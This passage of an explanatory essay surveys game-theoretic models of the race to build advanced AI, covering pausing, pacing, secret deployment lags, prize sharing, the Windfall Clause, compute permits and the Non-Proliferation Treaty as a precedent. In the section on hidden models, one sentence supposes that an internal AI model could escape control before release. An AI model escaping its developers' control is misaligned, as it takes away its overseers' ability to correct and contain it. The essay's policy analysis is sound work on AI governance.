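Each state chooses between pausing and racing. There is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced, and none if it paused. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys, including one in which at least 38 percent of AI researchers gave outcomes this bad a 10 percent chance or more. Such surveys support the number only loosely.

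When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(0.15/σ). "Pausing" is therefore closer to developing with every precaution than to leaving the contest, and a leader that pauses can still win.

A leader that is 0.2 ahead, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, wins 88 percent of the time if both states race or both pause. If it pauses while the follower races, its chance of winning falls to 62 percent. But pausing also cuts the chance of a catastrophe, which endangers both states, from 15 percent to about 6 percent, because catastrophe can then occur only if the follower wins.

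Roussel and colleagues find four possible strategic worlds, which differ in which choices are stable. Their formulas give these ranges of C:

| World | Stable outcome | C if the states are level | C if the leader is 0.2 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.59 | Below 1.35 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | 1.59 to 8.86 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, follower races | Does not occur | 1.35 to 3.56 |
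| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.86 | Above 3.56 |

When neither developer leads, the middle range is a stag hunt. With these values of W and σ, Subversion replaces Trust once the gap exceeds about 0.13. At that gap, the leader has a 79 percent chance of winning an even contest.

Subversion is the clearest case of a leader that isn't the holdout. With the same gap and C at 2, the payoffs are as follows, the leader's first:

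| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The leader does better by pausing, and the follower by racing, regardless of what the other does. Racing against a cautious leader raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, so reassurance about the leader's intentions will not change its choice. A mutual pause would give the follower a payoff of 0.12, less than the 0.21 it gets by racing while the leader pauses, so the participation condition fails for the follower rather than the leader.

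The two states could still strike a bargain. If the follower paused, it would be about 0.09 worse off and the leader about 0.37 better off. The leader therefore has reason to pay the follower to pause, whereas in the earlier deadlock example the follower had to pay the leader to join.

A smaller winner's advantage makes both states more willing to pause. If W falls to 0.7, the leader pauses alone once C exceeds 0.65, and the follower joins it above 2.19. If W stays at 1 and σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds are 0.70 and 1.57, because the follower then gains less from racing. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins. The result supports the claim that an unpredictable contest weakens the case for racing. To include a real chance that nobody can build superintelligence, the model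 would need another outcome.

Less obviously, lowering the 15 percent risk can widen the range of C in which only the leader pauses. At 5 percent, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the leader pauses alone once C exceeds 0.47, but the follower races until C reaches 5.93. At this lower risk, racing gives a smaller advantage, so the leader gives up little by pausing. For the follower, the danger falls further than the advantage does.

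Governments act on the cost they perceive, which Roussel and colleagues argue has been rising. They cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries warned of catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and a 2024 agreement by eleven countries and the European Union to form a network of AI safety institutes. These events show growing concern, but they don't show where C lies, because a government can fund a safety institute and still care more about winning. In Subversion, only greater concern in the follower could change the outcome, because the leading state already pauses.

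The model also assumes that each state chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, and that both have the same C. It ends when one state builds superintelligence, although in reality the loser might go on to build its own with less care. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and expect that adding more states would shrink the range in which pausing is rational.

### When restraint leaves the danger unchanged

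Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a greater catastrophe does nothing to deter a race that has already begun. Two identical states are ready to deploy AGI. With probability π it is aligned and worth V. The state that deploys first gets this value, less a share S that goes to the other, and pays a cost I. With probability 1 − π the AGI is misaligned, and each state loses D. The payoffs are:

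- Deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Letting the rival deploy: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Suppose V is 100, S is 0, I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 1,000. Deploying first is worth −130, and letting the rival deploy is worth −200. If D is 10,000, the payoffs are −1,930 and −2,000. Deploying first is better by 70 in both cases, even though its payoff is a large negative number. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region", which grows as D does.

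A leader that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has even more reason to go first. If it thinks its AGI would be aligned with probability π₁ and its rival's with probability π₂, deploying first has an extra benefit of D(π₁ − π₂), which Tan calls the saviour premium. With probabilities of 0.85 and 0.80, the premium is 50 when D is 1,000 and 500 when D is 10,000. So the developers most afraid of catastrophe can have the strongest reason to race, if they also think they are safer than their rivals.

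Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that firms may race towards something they expect to be bad for them. In their model, this happens when the market exceeds a critical size.

Tan assumes that if the leader holds back, a rival deploys at the same moment and with the same level of safety as the leader would have, so waiting protects nobody. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a cautious leader may still win and build a safe system. Tan's assumption fits two developers that are nearly level, with the decisive system almost ready, but it fits poorly when the leader is well ahead, because the follower can't immediately deploy what the leader withholds.

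Tan's result is also compatible with a leader that wants an agreement. A state in the suicide region expects to lose by deploying first and, in the example, to lose more if its rival does. If neither deploys, both get 0. A leader in that position would accept an agreement that reliably stopped its rival too, but it can't get the same benefit by stopping alone.

### Two firms that can adjust their speed

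In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh replace the single choice with a race in which two firms can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability.

Safety research and institutions can handle capability up to a safety threshold, which rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A firm at the threshold can stay there by developing at speed g. Disaster can strike only while the frontier is above the threshold, and the rate at which it strikes is called the hazard. The hazard never falls as the frontier moves further above the threshold, and in most cases it rises. If a firm stops developing while above the threshold, the danger remains until safety research catches up.

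A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability A′, earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βA′), so its profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Firms discount future profit at rate r, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, described earlier, only the leader may hold back while one firm is ahead, and firms that are level at the threshold advance together at speed g.

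Pacing together from the threshold carries no risk, and profits grow at rate g(α − β). For each unit of current profit, this is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)).

When the firms race together, profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but the hazard is no longer zero. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make a race from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual hazard. Racing together is then worth

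1 / (r − (α − β) + effective hazard).

Comparing the two expressions gives the lower cutoff for the effective hazard, (1 − g)(α − β), which is the extra growth in profit that both firms get by racing. At or above this cutoff, pacing together is at least as good as racing together.

The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows from full speed to g, its profit grows more slowly by (1 − g)α, and it gets none of the benefit β that a slower rival would bring. It will therefore slow down only at a higher hazard, above (1 − g)α.

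The cutoffs create three regimes. The last column uses an example with α at 2, β at 1 and g at 1/2:

| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Both racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not the racing profile | Above 1 |

In the lowest regime, either firm can abandon joint pacing and earn at least as much as it would if both raced. In the middle regime, both firms prefer pacing but can get stuck racing, as in the stag hunt.

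### What the leader gives up in the example

Fudenberg and Koh set the discount rate at 3 and choose a hazard that rises in proportion to the distance above the safety threshold, steeply enough that the effective hazard is 0.9. These values put the firms in the middle regime. The leader starts at the threshold, with a capability of 0.20, and the follower starts at 0.10. If the leader slows to speed 1/2 while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time.

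The table shows the value of each course of action to each firm, divided by that firm's starting profit. The follower's values and the leader's 0.3699 come from applying the paper's formulas to its example.

| Course of the race | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race throughout | 0.3448 | 0.3448 |
| Leader slows; once level, both pace | 0.3699 | 0.4691 |
| Leader slows; once level, both race | 0.3396 | 0.4282 |

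If the rival always races, slowing lowers the leader's payoff from 0.3448 to 0.3396. The leader gains a short period of safety but gives up its lead, and then faces the same dangerous race. If the rival will pace itself after catching up, slowing raises the leader's payoff by about 7 percent.

Slowing can be worthwhile even if the leader thinks the follower will probably race. If the follower's only possible responses are to pace or to race after catching up, slowing is worthwhile when the leader thinks pacing is more than about 17 percent likely, because it risks a loss of 0.005 for a possible gain of 0.025. That risk looks small, but the numbers are illustrative, and the risk depends on the size of the lead.

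The follower gains much more from the arrangement, about 36 percent, because it closes the gap during the slowdown and then shares a safe frontier. A leader that cares only about its own profit would accept this, but one that also values being ahead might not, because pacing eliminates its lead.

Above the upper cutoff, the leader would not need to trust the follower, because it would prefer some restraint however the follower behaved. If the effective hazard were 1.2, for example, racing would be worth 0.3125 to the leader, while slowing until the follower caught up would be worth 0.322, even if both then raced.

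That choice is available because the danger depends only on the frontier. A firm that is strictly ahead controls the frontier, so it can reduce the danger to both firms by slowing down. If two level firms are racing and one slows down, the other keeps advancing the frontier at the same speed, and the danger doesn't change. A tie therefore recreates the situation in Tan's model.

### When a leader lets the follower catch up

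Even when pacing is an equilibrium, a leader won't slow down from every position. Whether it slows until the follower catches up, which Fudenberg and Koh call "accommodation", depends on how far safety research is behind the frontier and how far the follower is behind the leader.

If safety research is far behind, a pause would last a long time, during which the existing system would remain dangerous and profit would stop growing, so the leader races forever. The leader is therefore least willing to pause when it is furthest beyond what safety research can handle. If safety research is close behind, the leader can pause until the research catches up, then advance at the pace of the research.

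A larger lead makes accommodation less attractive because the follower takes longer to catch up, so the leader has to hold back for longer before it gets the benefits of joint pacing. In the example, a leader at the safety threshold would rather race forever than slow down immediately if its lead were more than about 0.29. But once the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold will slow down however large its lead is.

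Armstrong et al. and Roussel et al. reach the opposite conclusion from Fudenberg and Koh about a wide lead because they model races that someone wins. A leader far enough ahead can be careful and still expect to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits continuously, and a leader that slows down for long enough always loses its position. A wide lead is therefore a reason to expect caution if the leader can stay ahead while being careful, but resistance if restraint must last until the follower catches up.

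Some leaders race first and pause later. In a second example, g is 0.9, which lowers the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2, and the effective hazard is about 0.202. One leader that starts above the safety threshold does best by racing a little further, stopping while the follower catches up, and then keeping pace with it. A developer that is racing may therefore still accept restraint later, but its rivals may not be able to tell what it intends.

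The follower also has a reason not to slow down early, because the longer it takes to catch up, the less attractive accommodation becomes to the leader. In this model, a follower that wants joint pacing should catch up as fast as it can. If an agreement instead held both firms at their current positions, the follower would have to accept second place.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience all make pacing easier to sustain. Faster safety progress reduces the growth that firms give up by staying at the threshold, and patient firms give more weight to the dangers they would meet later in a race. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety progresses almost as fast as development. Better safety research alone may therefore leave two firms racing because each expects the other to race.

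### Hidden models and the temptation to cheat

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can always see its rival's capability, but developers use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a deployment lag, L, during which a firm's new capability is invisible to its rival. A firm that has promised to pace can race in secret for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival sees anything. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap.

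In the middle regime, the threat of such a response can keep both firms pacing as long as the lag is short enough. To see how short, take the first example but hold the hazard constant at 0.9 whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Joint pacing is worth 0.400. Secretly racing is worth the following:

| Deployment lag | Value of cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 |
| 0.5 | 0.395 |
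| 0.61 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 |

Pacing fails the compliance condition if cheating goes undetected for more than about 0.61 units of time. By that point, the cheat would be about 0.3 ahead of its rival. The example doesn't define how long a unit of time is, so a regulator can't use it to work out how many months of secrecy are acceptable.

The lag matters only when the effective hazard is between the two cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, pacing isn't an equilibrium, however transparent the firms are. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium whatever the lag, because a firm is unwilling to race above the threshold even when its rival can't see it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the lag, which can help between the cutoffs, subject to the cost of verification.

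However, the analysis makes the convenient assumption that a hidden model starts to earn profit and create danger only when the firm deploys it. An internal model could escape control or speed up research before then. The earlier danger would make cheating less attractive to the firm, while the earlier benefits from faster research would make it more attractive.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that stopping is permanent and that all the danger comes from development, so a firm that stops can keep earning from what it has already built. The paper shows that if each firm immediately sees the other stop, the race has an end point where either firm can stop, knowing that the other will then stop too. That point comes no later than when a little more progress would raise a firm's profit by a smaller proportion than the hazard it adds,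 even if its rival stood still.

When firms learn about a stop only after a random delay, each would like to stop second, because it can keep gaining until it has confirmation that its rival has stopped. If news of a stop arrives slowly enough, racing forever also becomes an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh show that the problem gets worse when firms fear their rival may be a type that never stops. In a version where both firms would prefer to stop from the outset, they race until disaster if trust is low. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster can both be equilibria.

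Greater transparency does not always help in this setting. With faster detection, a developer loses less by waiting to see whether its rival stops first. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in detection can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, and a larger improvement can restore it.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information could be harmful, but for another reason. In their model, teams choose their level of safety only once, so teams that learn they are nearly tied have a reason to cut precautions and cannot respond afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what they observe, so visibility can support restraint. The case for transparency in an AI agreement therefore depends on whether members can react in time.

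### What the results depend on

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard and agree about it, but real developers don't, and the cutoffs are sensitive to disagreement. In the first example, a leader that puts the effective hazard at 0.4 values a joint race at about 0.417 and joint pacing at 0.400, so it will refuse to pace even if the follower correctly believes the hazard is 0.9. A developer can therefore hold out because it disagrees about the danger, even if it cares as much as others do about avoiding disaster. Evidence about the risk could change that developer's choice, but an appeal to cooperation would not.

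The assumption that disaster ends both firms' profits gives each an interest in the other's safety. If disaster ruined only the firm that caused it, a follower might welcome a reckless leader and wait for it to fail. Because the firms ignore the harm to everyone else, the lower cutoff marks only where restraint becomes good for the firms. Below it, racing can be profitable but very bad for society.

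The model also gives both firms the same safety threshold, so a given level of capability is equally dangerous in either firm's hands. A leader that considers its rival careless would worry more about letting it catch up. This saviour premium could keep the leader racing at a hazard that would otherwise make it slow down. If the leader were right about its rival, accommodation would also bring less safety than the model predicts.

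In the model, the threshold rises at the same speed, g, whether the firms race or pause. This may overstate safety progress during a pause if safety researchers need more capable models to study, or understate it if a pause lets developers move staff and computing power into safety work. With α at 2, β at 1 and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is an equilibrium only if g is at least 0.1, so the firms would prefer to race if safety progress almost stopped during a pause.

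The number of players may matter most for companies, since several labs are close to the frontier. Part of the argument in *Racing to Ruin* extends beyond two players. If every stop is immediately visible, a larger group of firms also ends up stopping, because each firm that stops knows the rest will see it, until one remains and prefers to stop too. This requires all the firms to be rational and to know that the others are, which is a stronger assumption in a larger group.

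*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models any number of identical labs, each choosing what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. If three labs followed a common rule that maximised their joint value, they would accept another month of delay to cut cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A lab choosing alone would require a cut of about 8.3 points. Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize, and a smaller part comes from each lab counting only a third of the hazard its own speed adds.

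In Gan's calibration, the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field has these lengths and risks:

| Arrangement | Length in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 14.6 | 81% |
| Common rule | 69 | 6% |

Gan assumes a 75 percent risk at full speed and sets the strength of the contest so that three labs race at that speed. The figures therefore illustrate the mechanism and can't serve as forecasts. The direction of the effect also depends on how each new lab changes the danger. In the table, the industry's total hazard at any given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, labs may slow down as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

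One lab's restraint also spreads less easily when there are more labs. If two labs are nearly level and one slows a little, the other slows too. With three nearly level labs, the others slow only if the prize is worth more than three times the stake that each lab keeps whether it wins or loses. With four, the prize must be worth more than eight times that stake. If it is worth less, the others speed up. A leader that would slow down against one rival may therefore need commitments from several before restraint is worthwhile.

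## Terms that pay the leader or preserve its lead

A leader that turns down an equal split may accept a different one. In the starting example, racing is worth 64 to the leader and 16 to the follower, while an agreement is worth 95 to the two together, 15 more than racing. Both sides gain from any split that gives the leader more than 64 and the follower more than 16. Some terms compensate the leader for giving up its advantage, while others slow everyone down and let the leader stay in front.

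### The bargaining range

The leader needs at least 64 of the 95 points, a share of about 0.67. The follower needs at least 16, so it will refuse any deal that gives the leader more than about 0.83. The shares between these limits form the bargaining range.

| Leader's share | Leader gets | Follower gets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | Leader refuses |
| 0.67 | 64 | 31 | Leader is indifferent |
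| 0.75 | 71.5 | 23.5 | Each gains 7.5 |
| 0.83 | 79 | 16 | Follower is indifferent |
| 0.90 | 85.5 | 9.5 | Follower refuses |

An equal split fails because it gives the leader 16.5 points fewer than the race would, and the follower 31.5 more. If the follower then gave the leader between 16.5 and 31.5 points, both would be at least as well off as in the race. But if law, public opinion or national pride rules out unequal terms, the two sides will race even though a better deal exists.

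The gain depends only on how much danger the agreement removes. It equals 100 × (q − k), where q is the chance of catastrophe in a race and k is the chance under the agreement. If q rises from 20 to 50 percent, the gain rises from 15 to 45 points and the range widens to between 0.42 and 0.89. If the agreement removes no danger, there is no gain for a side payment to divide, and the range shrinks to a single point at 0.80, the leader's chance of winning.

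Inspections also use up some of the 15 points, so no deal is possible if they take more than 7.5 from each side. In Gan's treaty model, even a workable proposal can fail because both countries expect a race and act accordingly.

A leader that values dominance for its own sake is harder to satisfy. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a follower could offer concessions if the leader has no interest in an equal treaty. Under their payoffs, an equal treaty is worth 1 to each side, and a race has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If winning is worth 2, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning values the race at 1.44, so it needs a concession worth at least 0.44. The follower values the race at 0.36, so it can give up as much as 0.64 and still do no worse than in a race. But if both sides value winning at more than about 2.22, the race is worth more to them combined than the treaty, and the follower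 can't offer enough. This assumes that the leader gains as much from a concession as the follower gives up.

### Payments and cross-shareholdings

The follower would gain 31.5 points from an equal split and can use some of that gain to compensate the leader. A company could offer cash, computing power, licences or access to customers, and a state could offer trade, investment or political concessions. A government that wants its companies to slow down could also pay them to do so.

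Payments between AI companies would raise antitrust problems. Drug makers have paid rivals to delay cheaper generic versions of their medicines, and in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) the US Supreme Court held that such payments can violate antitrust law. AI companies would have to show that they were buying safety and not simply less competition.

Cross-shareholdings, in which rivals own parts of each other, can pay the leader and weaken the incentive to race. Suppose the leader and the follower each buy 35 percent of the other at the values the race implies. The leader's shares cost more, so the follower pays a net 16.8. Whichever company wins the race then keeps 65 points and passes 35 to the other. Leaving the payment aside, racing is now worth 47.2 to the leader, slightly less than the 47.5 it would get from an equal split. With the payment included, the agreement gives the leader 64.3 and the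 follower 30.7, so both do better than in the original race.

The swap requires the follower to raise money before either company has won. It also gives both companies less reason to compete on price and quality, which is why competition authorities distrust shareholdings between rivals. States have no equivalent, because one state cannot sell another a fixed fraction of its future power.

### Prize sharing and the rush to deploy

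A share for the loser can also calm a race that is nearly over. Tan's two states must decide whether to deploy AGI first at a cost I. With probability π it is aligned and worth V, of which the state that waited gets a share S. Otherwise both states lose D. Two values of V determine what they do:

- Above the preemption threshold, I / ((1 − 2S)π), a state does better by deploying first than by letting its rival go first.
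- Above the survival threshold, (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), a state that deploys first also expects to gain overall.

In the suicide region, which lies between the two, each state rushes to deploy even though it expects a loss. In the table, I is 10, π is 0.5 and D is 100.

| Share for the state that waits | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Width of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 120 | 100 |
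| 0.25 | 40 | 160 | 120 |
| 0.45 | 200 | 218 | 18 |

A quarter share delays the rush, because AGI must be worth 40 instead of 20 before anyone goes first out of fear. But it also widens the region, because the state that deploys keeps less of the reward and needs a larger V to break even. At a share of 0.45, however, the region nearly closes, and at about 0.455 it disappears. Tan's formula for this critical share is (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D). The critical share rises towards one half as the catastrophe gets worse, reaching 0.495 when D is 1,000.

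A leader would not accept sharing on this scale. If the winner gets 55 percent of the prize and the loser 45, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning expects 53 percent, well below the 67 percent it needs to accept. This problem does not arise in Tan's model because the states are identical until one of them deploys.

The parties could avoid it by agreeing in advance on shares that don't depend on who deploys first. These could be unequal, for example 75 percent for the leader and 25 percent for the follower. With Tan's payoffs, deploying first would then bring no extra reward but would still incur the cost I, so neither state would have a reason to rush. They would need to share that cost, or each would wait for the other to bear it.

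Gan's model of three identical racing labs suggests that sharing the commercial prize could slow companies down and reduce the risk of catastrophe. Without sharing, the labs finish in 18 months and face an assumed 75 percent risk. If they pooled half of the prize and divided it equally, the formulas imply that they would take about 29 months and the risk would fall to 49 percent. Pooling all of it would extend the time to 55 months and cut the risk to 12 percent. A common rule on research effort would reduce the risk further, to 6 percent, because labs that only share the prize still ignore the danger their speed creates for one another.

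Inspections alone could make the final stage more dangerous. In Tan's account, reliable monitoring calms both sides while neither is close to deployment, but a state that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with prize sharing.

### A matchmaker that charges for cooperation

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes funding alignment research from the gains labs make by cooperating. A regulator would find pairs of labs with complementary computing power, data or discoveries, arrange for them to cooperate, and charge a fee for each deal to fund the research. Joining would be voluntary, so a lab would take part only if the fee were lower than both its gain from the deal and the cost of arranging one directly. A lab that bypassed the regulator would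 lose access to later deals.

The research raises π, the chance that AGI is aligned, until the suicide region closes. Kapelko shows that the region exists only while

(1 − π)D > IS / (1 − 2S).

When I is 10 and D is 100, research can never quite close the region if the loser gets nothing, because π would have to reach 100 percent. If the loser gets a quarter of the prize, the region closes when π reaches 95 percent, and if the loser gets 45 percent of the prize, it closes when π reaches 55 percent. Prize sharing and safety research therefore work much better together than either does alone.

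The scheme also creates the problem it tries to solve, because cooperation makes both labs' technology more valuable and brings deployment closer, leaving less time for safety research. Kapelko sets the fee equal to the expected harm from this acceleration, following the economist Arthur Pigou's principle that a tax should match the damage an activity does to others. But the fee rises with D, while the labs' gain does not. If π is 50 percent and the rate of safety learning equals the growth rate of the labs' assets, the full fee exceeds the gain once a catastrophe would cost more than the two labs' assets combined. The fee then rightly discourages the deal, but it raises no money for research.

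A leader may have its own reason to stay away, because each deal narrows its relative lead. Kapelko divides the gain from each deal equally. If the two labs' assets are worth 80 and 20, and cooperation adds 10 percent to the total, each gains 5 before the fee. That is about 6 percent for the larger lab and 25 percent for the smaller one.

The money could also do harm, because some alignment research makes AI more capable as well as safer. Kapelko shows that beyond a critical level of this leakage into capabilities, no number of deals lets safety win the race. Even without leakage, if safety research starts slowly, doubling the number of deals shortens the time to close the region by only about 29 percent. Kapelko expects the scheme to suit companies within one bloc better than the United States and China, whose export controls already prevent most cooperation.

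### The Windfall Clause and benefit sharing

Tan suggests the Windfall Clause as a way to give the loser a share, but its original design sends the money elsewhere. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies bind themselves to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits to the common good. They treat annual profits above about 1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, as a windfall. Their illustrative scale works like tax brackets:

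| Profits as a share of gross world product | Donated from profits in this bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company that earns $5 trillion in profits in 2060 donates about $488 billion, or roughly 10 percent. Even if all of the money went to the company's rivals, that share would be far below the 45 percent that nearly closes the suicide region in Tan's model. The donated share rises as a company's profits grow relative to gross world product, and it reaches 45 percent only when those profits equal about 64 percent of gross world product.

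O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly concerned with inequality and lost jobs. They argue that companies might sign because the expected cost is low and the promise could win goodwill, attract employees and reduce the risk of hostile regulation. A leader could get these benefits without any payment from a follower.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, ask whether the clause would also make a race safer. They add it to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can take more precautions when its lead is larger or enmity between the teams is lower. If the winner pledges a fraction τ of its prize, and d measures how little the teams value the donation, the clause multiplies enmity by

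(1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

When d is 0, a team values donated money as much as money it keeps, and when d is 1, it considers donated money wasted.

Suppose enmity is 1, the leader is 0.3 ahead, the pledge is half of the prize and d is 0.2. The leader's safety then rises from 30 to 54 percent, and its expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.49 despite the donation. The follower's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.22. The leader refuses only if its lead is more than 0.9, because it could then be almost completely safe without giving anything away. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous, which fits the wider bargaining range at higher values of q. They also find that a leader often has reason to sign after its advantage becomes public.

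The result depends on the companies caring where the money goes. If d is 1, the clause leaves enmity and safety unchanged and only makes everyone poorer, so a company that cares only about its own profits gains no incentive to be careful. Payments to rivals would create that incentive, but they would sacrifice the broad public benefit that O'Keefe and colleagues wanted.

Benefit sharing between states usually favors the follower. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals to distribute AI technology and resources to states behind the frontier so that they sign a treaty. They also cite a suggestion that leading states might welcome this because it could increase their share of the world market. If so, the leader could gain customers and lose little by sharing access. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that would let another state use a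 model privately without extracting its weights, possibly at a market price. The follower would get the service while the leader kept control of the technology.

A state that fears domination may care more about controlling AI systems than having access to them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) recommends designing systems that several companies or governments can direct together, which would reduce the pressure to be the first to control one. Joint control could reassure a follower that doesn't trust promises of future income. But the leader would have to give up sole control, which it may value most, so it would need more compensation in other parts of the agreement.

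### Terms that let the leader stay ahead

Some leaders may not want to give up their advantage for anything they expect others to offer. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it "essential that the US and its allies stay ahead" of authoritarian governments. An agreement that slows all developers without changing their ranking would be easier to reconcile with this position than one that lets China catch up.

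An equal rate limit preserves the leader's lead better than a common ceiling does. Suppose the leader is eight points ahead on Epoch AI's capability index and the frontier advances 14 points a year. If both sides must stop at a ceiling four points above the leader's current score, the follower reaches it in about 10 months and the lead disappears. If each side may instead advance by at most seven points a year, the gap stays at eight points, and the time the follower needs to cover it doubles from about seven months to 14.

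Who benefits also depends on what the agreement limits. Aarne and Petrie note that limits on inputs, such as computing power for training, leave room for better algorithms. A state with more chips can use them to run AI systems that do research, and so keep advancing. Limits on what systems can do would protect the follower more reliably, but they require capability tests that a determined developer can't cheat.

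Aarne and Petrie also compare two promises a leading state might make. The first is to preserve the balance of power by capping or sharing its AI capabilities. The second lets the state keep its lead if it promises not to use it to undermine other states' nuclear deterrents or threaten them with new weapons. They expect leaders to strongly prefer the second. Followers have reason to press for the first early, while they still have enough military and economic power to bargain. The second promise is also much harder to check, because the dangerous technology may not exist yet when the states sign.

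#### Permits based on past use

Emissions trading offers another way to protect those already in front. A government sets a limit on total emissions, issues permits that add up to it and lets companies trade them. The US law that created sulphur dioxide trading in 1990 allotted most permits to power plants according to the fuel they had burned between 1985 and 1987. The European Union gave away most of its carbon permits when trading began in 2005, largely based on past emissions.

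Applying this to AI compute would reduce everyone's use by the same proportion. If the leader used 60 units last year and its rivals used 40, a cap of 80 would give them 48 and 32. At a price of 1 per permit, the leader would receive for free what would cost it 48 at an auction. The allotment is therefore a side payment, even if the agreement includes no transfer of money.

Current proposals do not offer leaders this benefit. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes Plan A, under which companies would buy permits at auction to build computing power and robots, and the state would pay the revenue to citizens. The proposal in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would limit the computation used to run AI for consumers but exempt training, so it would do little to slow the development of more capable systems.

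Dividing permits by past use may also produce a split outside the bargaining range, because past use measures a developer's size rather than its chance of winning. A company with 60 percent of past compute would still refuse if it needed 67 percent of the prize and each side's share of the prize matched its share of permits. Between states, the follower could be the one that gets too little. If the United States and China divided permits according to the compute each has received since 2022, China would get about 12 percent, less than the 17 percent the follower needs in the example.

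#### A right to resume

A leader may accept a temporary pause, like the one in Plan A, more readily than a permanent limit. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Semafor that the group isn't opposed to growth.

Suppose a pause cuts the danger of the later race from 20 to 10 percent and leaves the leader's 80 percent chance of winning unchanged. The race is then worth 72 to the leader instead of 64, and 18 to the follower instead of 16. Both gain without any transfer between them. The leader would still accept if the pause reduced the prize's value by up to about 11 percent, or if it cut the leader's chance of winning to about 71 percent, but not if it did both.

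The right to resume reduces safety. In Gan's model of three labs, the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent under a common rule that can delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, compared with 6 percent if the labs can wait as long as they choose.

The agreement must also settle what happens if its members can't agree on when to restart. Aarne and Petrie discuss chips that stop large-scale work unless members keep renewing their permission. Any member with a veto could then demand concessions before renewing. They also consider a "ratchet", under which the rules can only become looser. This would protect a leader from new restrictions, but members couldn't tighten the rules if they discovered a new danger.

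### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave and cost

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the clearest precedent for an agreement that openly recognises existing leaders. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Every other member had to give up nuclear weapons and accept international inspections.

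In return, the treaty affirmed the other states' right to civilian nuclear technology and promised them help with it. The members with nuclear weapons agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A state that gave up the bomb also gained some assurance that its neighbours had done the same. The United States already protected allies such as West Germany and Japan.

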